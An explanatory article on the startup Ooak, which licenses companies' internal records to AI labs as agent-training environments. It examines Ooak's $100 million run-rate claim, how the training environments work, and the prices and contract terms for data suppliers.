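# Ooak and the sale of company records as AI training environments

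## What Ooak announced and what it sells

Ooak is a startup with offices in Paris and San Francisco. It pays companies for access to their internal records (emails, chats, documents, project files) and turns the records into simulated workplaces. Its customers are AI labs, which train large general-purpose AI models and use the simulated workplaces to train and test agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as email, files and databases. For example, an agent asked to reorder stock would look up the stock level, write to the wholesaler and place the order, while a chatbot would explain how to do it.

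On 1 December 2026 Ooak said that its revenue had passed a run rate of $100 million a year, which it calculated by scaling its monthly average for the previous two months up to a full year. Pierre-Louis Vouteau, the chief executive, gave the figure to the business magazine *Fortune*, which was the first to report it, in Shao (2026), *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*. Ooak repeated the figure the same day in a blog post and also put out a press release in French. Dina (2026) used both texts in an article for the technology site The Next Web, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*. In the blog post Ooak attributed the demand to frontier AI labs (those with the most capable models) in the United States.

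Ooak would not name any customers, citing confidentiality agreements, so outsiders do not know which buyers to ask about the figure. The figure's only source is Ooak's chief executive. The company's blog post repeats that number, so it adds no independent support.

In *Founding ML engineer*, a 2026 recruitment advert, Ooak (then called Ooak Data) claimed contracts with "the two largest AI labs in the world" and partnerships with several smaller ones. In a later advert that year, *Chief of staff*, it claimed three frontier labs and described its customers as American and its data partners as European. The adverts were meant to attract applicants, and "largest" could refer to revenue, staff or computing power. Still, they suggest that a handful of buyers account for most of the business.

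### From maths problems to office records

Ooak grew out of a failed sales pitch to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Vouteau was previously co-founder and chief operating officer of Visely, the British company behind the maths revision platform ExamSolutions. Around the start of 2024, he told Shao, he went to OpenAI with a plan for an AI tutor built on its technology. The lab preferred Visely's maths content, which it eventually bought to train its models.

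Butcher (2026), in *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR*, heard much the same story from Vouteau, but in this version he approached unnamed "frontier AI labs". The company also uses the plural in its *Chief of staff* advert, writing that Vouteau "sold data to frontier labs", so OpenAI may not have been the only buyer. The episode also doesn't show that OpenAI buys from Ooak today, since the seller then was Visely and it was selling maths problems.

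The problems were valuable because they came with answers. A researcher could give a model the question, compare its result with the known answer and see at once whether it was right. Vouteau extended this idea to company records. He reasoned that material on the internet is a static account of what people wrote, whereas companies hold a record of what people were trying to do at work, the steps they took and how it turned out. If the files include the outcome, it might be used to check a model's work, as the answers were for the maths problems.

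He started the company with Thomas Aubry, the chief technology officer, and Grégoire Lamy, the chief operating officer. Aubry had been head of data at PayLead, a French payments-data company, and had worked in a Samsung AI lab. Lamy was the first product manager at Epsor, a French employee-savings firm. A profile of Ooak Data on a recruitment site gives 2024 as the founding year, but the three founders have worked at it full-time only since December 2025, so the business behind the $100 million figure is in practice about a year old.

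Ooak had no outside investors until the summer of 2026, when it joined Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and coaches startups. At the end of September it closed a $3.7 million seed round (a startup's first substantial sale of shares). The investors were Y Combinator, Progressive Ventures, N1 Ventures, Transpose, Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham and Meta board member Charlie Songhurst. Ooak says it makes a profit on every deal and funds its growth from revenue, which would explain how it managed with such a small round.

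The staff grew from three people in June to about 30 in December. In another advert, Ooak Data's *Head of People*, the company counted four in June and sixteen at the time of writing, and expected around 25 by Christmas. Ooak therefore hired faster than it had planned a few months earlier. It now wants 100 staff by the end of 2027, most of them engineers in Paris and San Francisco, according to Business Quarter's *OOAK commercialises corporate data for AI* (2026). The San Francisco team is to find more corporate data and help sell it to the labs.

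Ooak has, by contrast, scaled back its plans for supplier companies, the businesses that license their records to it. Almost 70 organisations have signed, including law firms, finance firms and scientific research labs, and most of Ooak's suppliers have between 50 and 500 employees. The French press release set a target of 200 by June 2027. But in two job adverts, *Chief of staff* and Ooak Data's *Lead data engineer*, the company had said it would acquire and anonymize the records of more than 300 companies within six months, to build what it called Alexandria, "the world's largest library of real-world business workflow datasets". The adverts are undated, but *Chief of staff* has Ooak joining Y Combinator "this summer", which puts the end of the six months around the turn of the year. If so, Ooak has signed fewer than a quarter of the companies it was aiming for, and the new target is both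 lower and later. Companies also sign before their datasets are finished, so the gap in usable records may be wider.

### How an agent learns in a simulated office

The labs buy this material mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires an environment for attempting the task and a way to score the attempt, but nobody has to write out the correct steps in advance.

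In its *Founding ML engineer* advert, Ooak compared its training environments to video games and listed their parts: a set of tools, a real-world dataset as the starting point, a list of tasks, and an agent whose performance on those tasks Ooak measures. A grader does the measuring, and it can be a program, a second AI model or a checklist. A program is enough for some tasks, because it only has to check whether a database contains the right entry. Judging whether an email to an annoyed client struck the right tone takes a model or a person with a list of criteria.

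Shao relays Vouteau's example of an inventory order that Ooak can link to later records showing whether the goods reached a warehouse. In an invented case of this kind, the environment starts on the morning when a manager at a small manufacturer had to reorder a part that was running low. The agent can read the stock table, price lists from two wholesalers, and a chat thread in which a colleague complains that one of the wholesalers has been delivering late. No single source is enough, so the agent has to find all three, choose a wholesaler and a quantity, and place the order. The grader scores the result using the company's later records of how the real order went.

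Suppose the model attempts this task eight times and passes three times. The training program slightly changes the model's internal numbers so that the choices it made in the three passing attempts become more likely and the choices in the five failed ones less likely. The hope is that repeating this over many tasks gives the model a general habit, such as checking the chat for warnings before it trusts a price list. When a training method compares attempts in this way, the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails, because all the attempts have the same result. This is one reason for a seller to adjust the difficulty of its tasks to the newest models, as Ooak says it does.

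The delivery record is a weaker answer key than the one that came with Visely's maths problems, because it only shows what happened to the order the manager placed. If the agent picks the other wholesaler, no record shows whether those goods would have arrived on time, so the grader has to judge whether the choice was sensible. Other office tasks are closer to maths. Le Fil IA's *OOAK reconstitue des situations de travail d'entreprises pour entraîner les agents IA* (2026), a digest that AI agents wrote from an article on the French site FrenchWeb, mentions one: dealing with a discrepancy in a delivery. The number of boxes that arrived is a fact about the past, and nothing the agent does can change it. Recorded outcomes will therefore be much more useful for grading some tasks than others.

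On an earlier version of its website, Ooak Data described three stages for turning the records it licenses into training environments. It first obtains the records from companies, with the links between documents, conversations and tools intact. It then makes what it calls a digital twin, a copy in which software has altered names, dates and proprietary content but kept the structure and relationships. Finally, it writes tasks that take many steps and several tools, and packages them with the twin as an environment. According to the *Chief of staff* advert, getting from raw data to a finished environment takes three weeks, a third of the time it took when the company launched.

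Vouteau told Butcher that, for now, most of the records arrive as one-off extracts rather than a continuous feed. The environment a lab buys shows a company as it was over some past period. The lab can use it to train an agent, or only to test one and see where it fails. The December announcement was about the labs, but the same early website also offered environments to AI startups and to ordinary companies that wanted to try out an agent before deploying it.

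### Why a lab would want a company's old emails

Ooak is part of a broader move towards training environments. Marco Mascorro, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, described the change to Fortune (2026) in March while praising Deeptune, another company that builds them. Mascorro said models used to depend mainly on data labelled by people and now increasingly learn by taking actions and receiving rewards. Deeptune says it has built hundreds of "training gyms" for leading labs. Training environments don't require real company records, though, because a developer can invent an office, fill it with made-up emails and train an agent there.

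The case for real records comes mostly from the people who sell them. Ooak Data made it in *The data problem in agentic AI*, an essay published on its website in February 2026. A chatbot learns from pairs of inputs and outputs, and the internet has plenty of suitable text. An agent needs examples of whole sequences: a goal, a first action, its result, a correction, and each later action until the task ends. People rarely publish those. A company's public report gives the decision but omits the three weeks of messages in which staff debated it, dropped one plan and found an error in a spreadsheet. Vouteau made the same case in the announcement, saying that the labs have taught AI to reason and now need it to understand how real work gets done, "which public data simply can't show".

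He also told Butcher that the "gold" in the records lies in the interactions more than in the content, and that the labs care about how people do the work, not who does it. If that is right, it helps Ooak commercially, because a supplier can more easily part with a pattern of work than with its clients' names.

Ooak's argument is plausible as a description of what the internet lacks, but its evidence that this lack holds agents back is less useful now. The essay relies on benchmark results from 2023 and 2024. In one of those benchmarks, a test of web tasks called WebArena, the best agent built on GPT-4 succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 78% for people. Those scores come from models several generations old, so they don't show what agents can do today. They also don't show why the agents failed. The models may have seen too few examples of office work, or they may not have been very good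 yet.

The more serious difficulty is that synthetic data, meaning examples that people or models invent, is a cheaper alternative. Ooak conceded in the essay that synthetic data works up to a point. It cited FireAct, a 2023 project in which researchers trained a much smaller model on 500 sequences of actions generated by GPT-4 and improved its score on a question-answering test by 77%. Ooak replies that invented examples inherit the limits of the model that invents them. In its view, a model that has never seen how a real company muddles through a contradictory set of project tickets cannot imitate this convincingly, so an agent trained on its output will not learn to cope with real tickets.

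That reply depends on how much of a real company's mess current models are unable to invent, and that amount may shrink as models improve. An experiment could settle the question by training one agent on real records and another on invented ones, then comparing them on the same unseen tasks. None of the research that Ooak cited in the essay made that comparison. The closest is AgentTuning, a 2023 project from which Ooak concluded that the quality and variety of the example sequences matter more than the design of the model. Real records might well supply that quality and variety, but invented records might too if they were made carefully enough.

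## What the $100 million figure measures

Ooak says AI labs are buying real company records before anyone has run that comparison. It measures these purchases by its $100 million run rate, which is its average monthly revenue over two months multiplied by 12. That works out to about $8.3 million a month, or about $16.7 million over the two months. Shao's article came out on 1 December, so the two months were probably October and November 2026.

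The claim is that Ooak earned at least $16.7 million in two months. The other $83.3 million is a projection that assumes it will keep earning at the same rate for the next ten months.

Such a short window makes the figure sensitive to timing. Ooak multiplies two months of revenue by six, so a $1 million sale on 30 November adds $6 million to the run rate, while the same sale a day later adds nothing until Ooak recalculates the figure. OpenAI's advertising business had a similar jump that week. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put ChatGPT advertising at an annualized $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period.

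### Four businesses with the same run rate

The businesses in this table are invented. Each earns $16.7 million in two months and could then truthfully announce a run rate of $100 million.

| Invented business | The two months | The next ten months | Revenue over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $8.3 million each | $8.3 million a month | $100 million |
| One big contract | $12 million from one contract, $4.7 million from other sales | The other sales continue at the same pace | $40.2 million |
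| Fading | $8.3 million each | $2 million a month | $36.7 million |
| Growing | $8.3 million each | $12 million a month | $136.7 million |

The example of the business with one big contract is relevant to Ooak, which claimed three frontier labs as customers in a job advert. With so few large buyers, a single order could make up most of two months' revenue. In the example, the run rate would be only $28 million without the $12 million contract.

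The figure could also be too low as a forecast. Ooak grew from three staff to about 30 in half a year, and if its sales are still rising, an average over the past two months understates their current level. But $100 million is almost certainly more than Ooak earned in the past year, because the company was tiny in June and says it has only just passed this level.

### Run rate, recurring revenue and signed contracts

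Butcher's headline has "$100M ARR", but the article describes the figure as an annual revenue run rate. ARR usually stands for annual recurring revenue, the amount customers pay per year under contracts that the seller expects them to renew. The measure became popular with companies that sell software subscriptions. According to a U.S. Department of Justice indictment concerning one of them, the San Francisco startup SKAEL, the customer subscribes and the seller counts the revenue evenly over the subscription. If 1,000 customers each pay $1,000 a year and nearly all renew, an ARR of $1 million is a good forecast of next year's sales.

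Garfinkle (2025) explains in *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'* that software investors used to distinguish ARR from two related measures. One was the value of signed contracts for services that had not yet started, 80% to 90% of which typically became ARR. The other was recognized revenue, which is revenue the company had booked in its accounts. Audited annual revenue is the recognized revenue for a full financial year after an independent accountant has examined the books.

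These measures can differ widely for the same deal. Suppose a lab signs a $24 million contract in November, and the seller will deliver training environments evenly over two years from January. The seller's signed contract value immediately rises by $24 million. Its run rate for October and November doesn't change, because it hasn't delivered anything yet. Its revenue for the following year will include $12 million from the contract. It could also count $12 million as recurring revenue from January if it had good reason to expect the lab to renew.

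Suppose the lab buys a finished batch of environments for $12 million and receives it in November. That sale adds $72 million to the seller's run rate, $12 million to its revenue for the year and nothing to its recurring revenue.

Ooak's sales are probably closer to the finished batch, since most of its records arrive from suppliers as one-off extracts. A lab could still have a long contract with Ooak, such as one for a new batch every quarter, but neither Butcher nor Shao reports such a contract or any renewal. Vouteau's description to Shao supports the term "run rate" but not "annual recurring revenue".

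Ooak may also have some choice about which month it books a sale in. A company books revenue when it delivers the goods or provides the service, the accounting professor Bradley Bennett told Garfinkle, but the contract's wording can leave room for discretion. If a lab receives a dataset in November and has until January to reject it, a cautious seller would wait before booking the revenue. Because the run rate multiplies revenue in the window by six, a few such decisions could shift it by tens of millions of dollars.

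Sellers must also decide whether to count the whole price or only their own share of it. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion, while Axios and other outlets had reported $70 billion the month before. This choice accounted for the gap, as the higher figure was an attempt to follow the method of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. When a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can count the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Both companies comply with American accounting rules. According to Francine McKenna, the accounting professor Mills consulted, the difference depends on how each company sees its role, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering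 the product.

On that test, Ooak would probably count the full price, since it deals with the labs itself and builds what they buy. If so, its $100 million includes money it has to pass on to supplier companies. A middleman who introduced those suppliers to the labs for a commission would report far less revenue from the same sales.

### Loose definitions and who polices them

American accounting rules are unlikely to define what a startup may call ARR. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes those rules, asked for comments on standardizing financial key performance indicators, the summary measures companies publish alongside their formal accounts. The accountants' society TXCPA replied in *FASB Financial Key Performance Indicators for Business Entities Proposal* (2025) that the project was not a high priority. It was willing to support optional definitions of common measures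 such as free cash flow but opposed industry-specific measures. In June 2026 the board decided not to take up the project and dropped its research, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds June 24 Meeting* (2026).

Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle that founders count trial projects, one-time deals and contracts that haven't started as recurring revenue. Some of those contracts let the customer leave at any time for any reason. Palazzolo's *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR* describes startups that pitch "contracted ARR", the revenue that signed contracts could bring once the startup delivers. Palazzolo's *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses* reports that others have added one-off consulting fees to their recurring revenue. By October 2026, founders and investors were asking whether AI companies clearly separate active business from contracts that haven't produced sales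 yet, according to Chang's *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (2026).

Garfinkle cites an investor who partly blames Y Combinator, which has backed Ooak. The investor complained that founders ten weeks into the programme think it reasonable to annualize whatever they have in week nine. Y Combinator didn't respond to Garfinkle. Ooak used two months rather than one good week, and Vouteau disclosed the formula, so anyone can work out the original two-month figure. He has not said whether "revenue" means work delivered, invoices sent or contracts signed by the labs. In its ordinary sense, it should mean delivered work.

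### "Profitable on every deal"

Vouteau presents the profit on each deal as the money behind Ooak's expansion. "Profitability has become our growth capital," he told Butcher.

Profit on a deal is the price minus the costs of that deal. For Ooak, those costs would include the payment to the supplier company and perhaps the hours Ooak's staff spend removing names and building the environment. The calculation normally leaves out costs that belong to no single deal, such as managers' salaries, research and rent. A company that makes a profit of $100,000 on each of ten deals but spends $1.5 million on everything else loses $500,000 overall.

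Overheads may matter less at Ooak than in that example, if its revenue figure is right. Thirty staff at an assumed $200,000 each a year, including taxes and office space, would cost $500,000 a month, against claimed monthly revenue of $8.3 million. Computing could add a good deal, since Ooak recently began training its own small models to test datasets. Even so, a company with that much revenue and healthy profits on its deals would probably make money overall.

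Ooak hasn't said how large the profits are, and a deal counts as profitable however little it makes. Mills sensibly warns against trusting AI companies' profit claims in general until they come with proper financial documents. For example, Anthropic's reported operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 left out the cost of paying staff in shares.

Ooak's payments to suppliers allow a rough estimate of its gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs). Vouteau told Shao that Ooak pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal, depending on the records. Its roughly 70 agreements would therefore cost between $3.5 million and $70 million, though Ooak says it can offer more for especially rare data. If Ooak earned $100 million from those records and had no other direct costs, its gross margin could be between 30% and 96.5%.

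Even that comparison is unreliable, because it sets a projected year of sales against every agreement Ooak has signed so far. Ooak says it earned $16.7 million in two months. Payments of $3.5 million would leave a large surplus, while payments of $70 million would be more than four times that revenue. Payments would equal revenue if the average supplier received about $240,000, towards the low end of Ooak's range. A higher average wouldn't prove that Ooak was losing money, because it presumably had sales before October, can go on selling the same records, and may not yet have paid for records it hasn't received.

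Ooak's margin would be much higher if several labs bought the same dataset. Suppose Ooak pays a supplier $400,000 for records, spends $100,000 turning them into an environment, and sells it to one lab for $600,000. Ooak keeps $100,000, a margin of 17%. If two more labs each pay $600,000, revenue rises to $1.8 million while costs stay at about $500,000, and the margin becomes 72%. The supplier's licence would have to allow sales to more than one lab, and a lab that wants an edge over its rivals might pay extra to be the only buyer. At $1.2 million for exclusive use, the margin would be 58%.

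Resale also makes "profitable on every deal" harder to interpret. Suppose the first lab pays only $300,000 for that environment. If Ooak expected three buyers, it could assign a third of the $500,000 cost to each sale and record a profit of about $133,000 on the first, even though it had not yet recovered $200,000 of the cost. If no other lab bought the dataset, Ooak would lose that $200,000. The claim is strongest if Ooak counts only datasets that have already earned back their full cost.

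A company with three frontier labs and a few smaller buyers as customers can sell each dataset only a handful of times before it needs new records to sustain its run rate. If Ooak sold much of its existing stock to several labs in October and November, its revenue in those months could have been unusually high.

### What the small seed round shows

Ooak's $3.7 million seed round offers some support for its account. A company with so little outside money can't run large losses for long unless it borrows or has other financing. Ooak has hired about 27 people since June while also paying suppliers, and the money most likely came from customers.

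However, a company can have plenty of cash without making a profit. If the labs pay Ooak in advance and Ooak pays its suppliers later, its bank balance could stay high for months while it loses money on its deals. It would still owe environments to the labs and payments to the suppliers, and a run rate includes neither obligation.

The round is weaker evidence for the $100 million itself. It closed at the end of September, so the investors probably committed their money before Ooak had earned the revenue behind the figure. They may have seen contracts or orders that pointed to it. But startup investors don't necessarily audit the companies they back, as Garfinkle notes, and they often rely mainly on trust when vetting them.

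### Documents that would verify the claim

Ooak could let an accountant or a prospective investor check the figure under a confidentiality agreement, without publicly naming its customers. Recent American fraud cases, none of them connected with Ooak, show which documents founders have faked and so can help the checker decide what to request.

The founder of Kalder, a New York startup that sold customer rewards programmes, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in May 2026. Kalder told investors that its annual recurring revenue had reached $1.2 million by March 2024, according to *Kalder CEO Pleads Guilty To Securities Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The founder kept one set of accurate books and showed investors another, sent them a forged contract, and presented brands on heavily discounted trials as users of its product. American Banker's *NY fintech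 founder Gökçe Güven charged in $7M fraud case* reports that, according to prosecutors, Kalder had brought in only about $60,000 in total by April 2025.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that SKAEL's former chief executive had claimed more than ten times the company's real recurring revenue and forged bank statements to show customer payments, according to Accounting Today's *SEC charges tech CEO with $30M fraud*. The SEC has also brought cases over forecasts. In August 2026, it filed settled charges against an AI startup for allegedly misrepresenting projected revenue and existing customer demand, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026).

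For Ooak, the useful documents would be these:

- Contracts and invoices for the two months, with proof that Ooak delivered the work. The delivered work should add up to at least $16.7 million. After Kalder's forged contract, a careful checker would also confirm the largest ones with the labs.
- Cash receipts, in bank statements that come directly from the bank. Some labs may pay weeks after delivery, so a gap between invoices and receipts is normal, but later statements should show it closing.
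- Monthly revenue for at least the past year, broken down by customer. This would show whether October and November were typical and how much of the business would disappear if the largest lab stopped buying.
- Contract lengths, cancellation rights and renewals. If the labs buy one batch at a time, repeat orders are the next best evidence, especially from labs that first bought early in 2026.
- Costs for each dataset, including what Ooak has paid the supplier and what it still owes, next to the sales of that dataset so far. These are the records behind "profitable on every deal".
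- Annual accounts and an auditor's report, which the checker should confirm with the auditor. The SEC has accused the founder of CaaStle, a clothing-rental technology company, of giving investors false audit reports, as FX News Group's *SEC files charges against CaaStle founder in connection with $250M offering fraud* describes.

A job applicant or a company thinking of licensing its records is unlikely to see most of this, but either could ask Ooak how much revenue it booked over the past twelve months and what share came from its largest customer. Ooak could answer both without naming any lab.

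## Licensing a company's records: sellers, prices and terms

Ooak's typical supplier is an operating company that licenses out a copy of its records and keeps using the originals. Other brokers buy mostly from startups that are closing, which have less to lose and usually accept less money.

### From the first approach to an approved sample

Ooak prefers suppliers with 50 to 500 employees, probably for practical reasons. People in a ten-person firm settle most things in person and leave few written records. A company with 20,000 staff has plenty of records, but also a legal department and hundreds of systems to connect. A firm of 200 probably has separate sales, finance and operations teams that have to write to each other, and a chief executive who can agree to the deal.

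The supplier then specifies which records Ooak may access. Centific, which also licenses business records for AI labs, offers a similar choice. It says on its sales page, *Enterprise Data*, that suppliers pick the applications, teams and time periods, and it promises to write their exclusions into the code that extracts the files. A supplier might include three years of support tickets and the operations team's chat channels, but leave out personnel files and private messages. Excluding a folder isn't always enough, because someone in personnel may have forwarded a complaint to the operations channel. Excluding too much can also leave the records incomplete. Without email, for example, a ticket that somebody resolved by email would be missing its resolution.

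Ooak retrieves the correspondence and files directly from the tools employees use, according to Shao. The supplier's administrator has to give Ooak's software access to those tools, but read-only access is enough, which lets the software copy messages but not edit, delete or send them. Shao doesn't mention read-only access when describing the agreements, so a supplier should ask for it in writing, along with an expiry date. Ooak mostly takes one-off extracts, so it has little need for access once it has its copy. Read-only access doesn't limit how much the software copies, and access granted by an administrator may cover every mailbox in the company, so the supplier should also restrict it to the agreed teams.

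After Ooak extracts the records and replaces the names in them, the supplier can inspect a sample and must approve the release before any lab receives the data. This protects the supplier against a bad release more than against a leak at Ooak, which may already hold the original records unless its software replaces the names on the supplier's own systems.

A small sample can also miss clients' secrets. Suppose one message in every 1,000 still contains one, or about 2,000 messages in a dataset of two million. A supplier that reads 300 messages picked at random has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of finding none of them. It would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A supplier should choose the sample itself and also search the whole dataset for the names of its clients, products and senior staff.

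The timing of a payment in Ooak's range of $50,000 to $1 million matters nearly as much as the amount. A supplier paid on signing has little to worry about if no lab wants the records. If the fee depends on a sale to a lab, the supplier could spend weeks working with lawyers and extracting the records and receive nothing. Paying when the supplier approves the release is a reasonable compromise, although it gives the supplier a reason to approve too quickly.

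### What makes records valuable

Links between tools are probably the most important feature of a company's records. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The IT ticket records the complaint, engineers discuss the cause in the chat app Slack, an email contains the solution, and the code-hosting service GitHub has the change that fixed it. Someone with only the Slack messages wouldn't know what the complaint was or how it was resolved. With all four records, a developer can build a task that gives an AI agent the ticket and checks whether it finds the fault.

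Like Vouteau's inventory order, that example has a known outcome. A year of messages about a product the company never launched would be harder to use, because nobody found out which arguments were right.

The variety and depth of a company's records can affect their value more than the quantity. Nick Heiner leads work on simulated workplaces at Surge AI, which buys company data to build them. He told *MIT Technology Review* that Slack messages alone, if they have enough variety and depth, can be more valuable than a different company's messages, emails and calendars together, according to Newsroom America's summary of the magazine's report, *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Variety means many kinds of work, and depth means that people explain their reasoning instead of replying "ok". Google paid $10 million for Spirit Airlines' data, which included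 about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million items from Microsoft Teams, according to a court filing cited in SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). The price was less than half a cent per email or Teams item, which fits Heiner's view.

Messy records can also be useful. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells labs a mock holding company in which agents practise, told *Forbes* that labs need the noise of real workplaces to test models accurately. A supplier that deletes abandoned drafts and duplicate spreadsheets before the sale might therefore lower the value of its files. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* reproduces a long passage of the *Forbes* article.

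These are all buyers' and sellers' opinions. No company has released tests comparing training on real-world data with the alternatives, as Newsroom America notes, so nobody can yet say how much an extra tool or another year of history improves a model's performance.

### Why the right price is hard to find

AI labs make this harder by keeping their needs secret. If a lab asks for insurance claims, its rivals could infer that its models handle them poorly or that it plans a product for insurers. Labs therefore tell data vendors only part of what they want. "They share what we need to know," Vouteau told Shao.

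Suppose a lab would pay $900,000 for a freight company's records of disputed deliveries, because its agents keep failing at such disputes, while other labs would pay $100,000. The freight company doesn't know that the first lab would buy them. If Ooak knows, it can offer the company $200,000 and keep most of the difference. If it doesn't, Ooak may turn the records down, or pay $200,000 and find only the $100,000 buyers. When no lab has asked for records, the small models that Ooak trains to test datasets can help it judge what to recommend, but the supplier has no such test.

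There is also little established market price to consult. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, documented AI data deals from 2020 to 2025 and found a fragmented market with five pricing mechanisms, ranging from per-unit pricing to commissioned work. They also list context-dependence as one of data's distinctive properties. In the freight example, the records are worth nine times as much to one lab as to the others, so even a published price from an earlier sale might be a poor guide.

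Suppliers can best protect themselves by getting competing offers. The broker Nyne promises to beat a qualifying written offer for the same data and rights. On its sales page, *Company data partnerships*, Nyne advises suppliers to separate contracted cash from advertised ranges and possible future revenue. This advice applies to Nyne's own advertised range, which says partnerships are "commonly worth $100K or more". Nyne also warns that a larger headline number may involve a different dataset or broader rights.

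In pitches that *WIRED* reviewed, brokers offered companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for documents, emails, Slack messages and tickets, and one email raised the possibility of $2 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The $2 million figure is twice the top of Ooak's usual range. These are offers, so they don't show that any company received that much, and a broker has an incentive to put a large number in the first email to get a reply.

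### Startups that close or change hands

Failed startups have actually received much less. SimpleClosure, which handles the paperwork of closing a startup, launched a service called Asset Hub in April 2026 to license the startup's code, documents, emails and chats. By then it had processed nearly 100 such deals in a year, with payouts of $10,000 to $100,000 per company, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. heise online's *Lucrative internal data* puts the total for almost 100 datasets at more than $1 million. If the total was close to $1 million, the average was a little over $10,000 per dataset, near the bottom of the range.

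Payouts seem to have risen since. By October, Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals, and SimpleClosure expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year. Even with 250 deals by then, the average would be over $40,000, though a few large sales could account for much of the total.

One founder, Keelan Miskell, received roughly $25,000 through SimpleClosure for the code of a crypto startup and expected about $15,000 more for its files and messages in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack. Cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails, project tickets and Google Drive files for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Its long history for a startup probably explains part of the price. Cielo24's chief executive, Shanna Johnson, had been unsure how to pay the company's bills, and the sale allowed it to close in an orderly way.

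A closing startup can accept a low offer because its records are otherwise worth almost nothing to it and it has no future sales to lose to competitors. The people who wrote the messages in those records rarely benefit, since the proceeds typically go to senior creditors and investors.

A dissolved company can't tell a buyer what an abbreviation in its spreadsheets meant, or pay compensation if a former client complains. SimpleClosure addresses part of this by acting as an intermediary. In *For data asset buyers*, it tells AI companies that they can contract with it directly instead of with dozens of startups, and promises that each dataset comes from a real company that went through a real dissolution. That promise covers where the records came from, but not whether the startup had the right to sell everything in them.

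Startups also attract offers when another company buys them. At the end of June 2026, the AI agent startup Warmly announced that the software company HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later Mercor, a data company that supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, emailed Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald, and offered up to $300,000 to buy or license the startup's Slack chats, GitHub records, project-management data, Google Drive files and meeting transcripts. Greenwald refused, and turned down several similar approaches over the following days. An acquired startup has more reason to refuse than a closed one, because it still has customers and staff, and its new owner may want to keep the records private.

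### A $500,000 offer to a 200-person firm

Suppose Ooak offers $500,000, or $2,500 per employee, to a firm with 200 employees and an annual profit of $4 million. That is within Ooak's stated range, which runs from $100 per employee ($50,000 for a firm of 500) to $20,000 per employee ($1 million for a firm of 50).

The firm's costs are assumptions, but they show how to do the calculation.

| Item | Assumption | Amount |
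|---|---|---|
| Fee | One payment | $500,000 |
| Staff time | 300 hours at $100 for scope, access and sample checks | −$30,000 |
| Legal review | Client contracts, employee privacy and negotiation | −$60,000 |
| Risk of a leak | 2% chance of a $5 million loss | −$100,000 |
| Help to competitors | 1% less profit for three years | −$120,000 |
| Expected gain | | $190,000 |

The expected gain is $950 per employee, well under half of the headline figure. It depends mostly on the chance of a leak. If that chance were 6% instead of 2%, the firm would lose $10,000 on average. The trade is too new for anyone to know the leak rate reliably, and an average understates the risk to a firm that makes $4 million a year and might not survive a $5 million loss.

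The risk of helping competitors is harder to quantify. Frawley (2026), in *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business*, warns companies that their data "could soon be sharpening your competitors' tools". If the firm's advantage is an unusual way of pricing repairs, an agent trained on its records might learn the method and apply it for anyone who rents the model. Most firms' records are less distinctive. If this firm's are too, and it refuses, Ooak can license similar records from a rival, and the firm will face the same improved agents without the $500,000. Refusing therefore protects the firm mainly when its records are rare, which is also when Ooak pays the most.

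At $50,000, the bottom of Ooak's range, staff time and legal review alone would cost the firm more than the fee. The firm could cut those costs by licensing only a few low-risk systems.

The firm should also check whether $500,000 is the amount it would receive or the price the lab pays. Protege, a broker that also handles medical and sports data, keeps 25% to 30% of a licensing deal on average, according to The Information. On a $500,000 sale, that would leave the supplier $350,000 to $375,000. Protege had handled at least $100 million of data deals in 2026 by mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, 财联社 reported.

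### What the contract should settle

Ooak licenses records rather than buying them, so its suppliers would normally keep their intellectual property and permit certain uses of it. Google offered similar terms when it proposed paying Android developers for their code in June 2026: "This is non-exclusive. You keep 100% of your IP." But a supplier that grants a permanent licence for every use has given away nearly as much as in a sale. The contract should settle who owns the altered copy of the records and the tasks that Ooak writes from them.

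An exclusive licence stops the supplier from licensing the same records to Mercor or anyone else, so it should cost Ooak more. The supplier can't license them elsewhere even if prices rise or Ooak never finds a buyer, so it can ask for the exclusivity to end after a year, or sooner if no lab has bought. A non-exclusive licence is less suitable when a lab wants to use the records as a test, because a test loses its value once models have trained on the same material elsewhere.

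The terms on resale determine who gains if the records prove popular. With a flat fee, the supplier receives the same $500,000 whether Ooak sells to one lab or five. If the supplier instead negotiated 20% of every sale after the first, and Ooak sold to three labs at $700,000 each, the supplier would receive another $280,000. It would also need a right to check Ooak's sales figures, because it couldn't otherwise know how many labs had bought the records. The contract should specify whether a lab may pass the records to its contractors, and what happens to the records if another company acquires Ooak.

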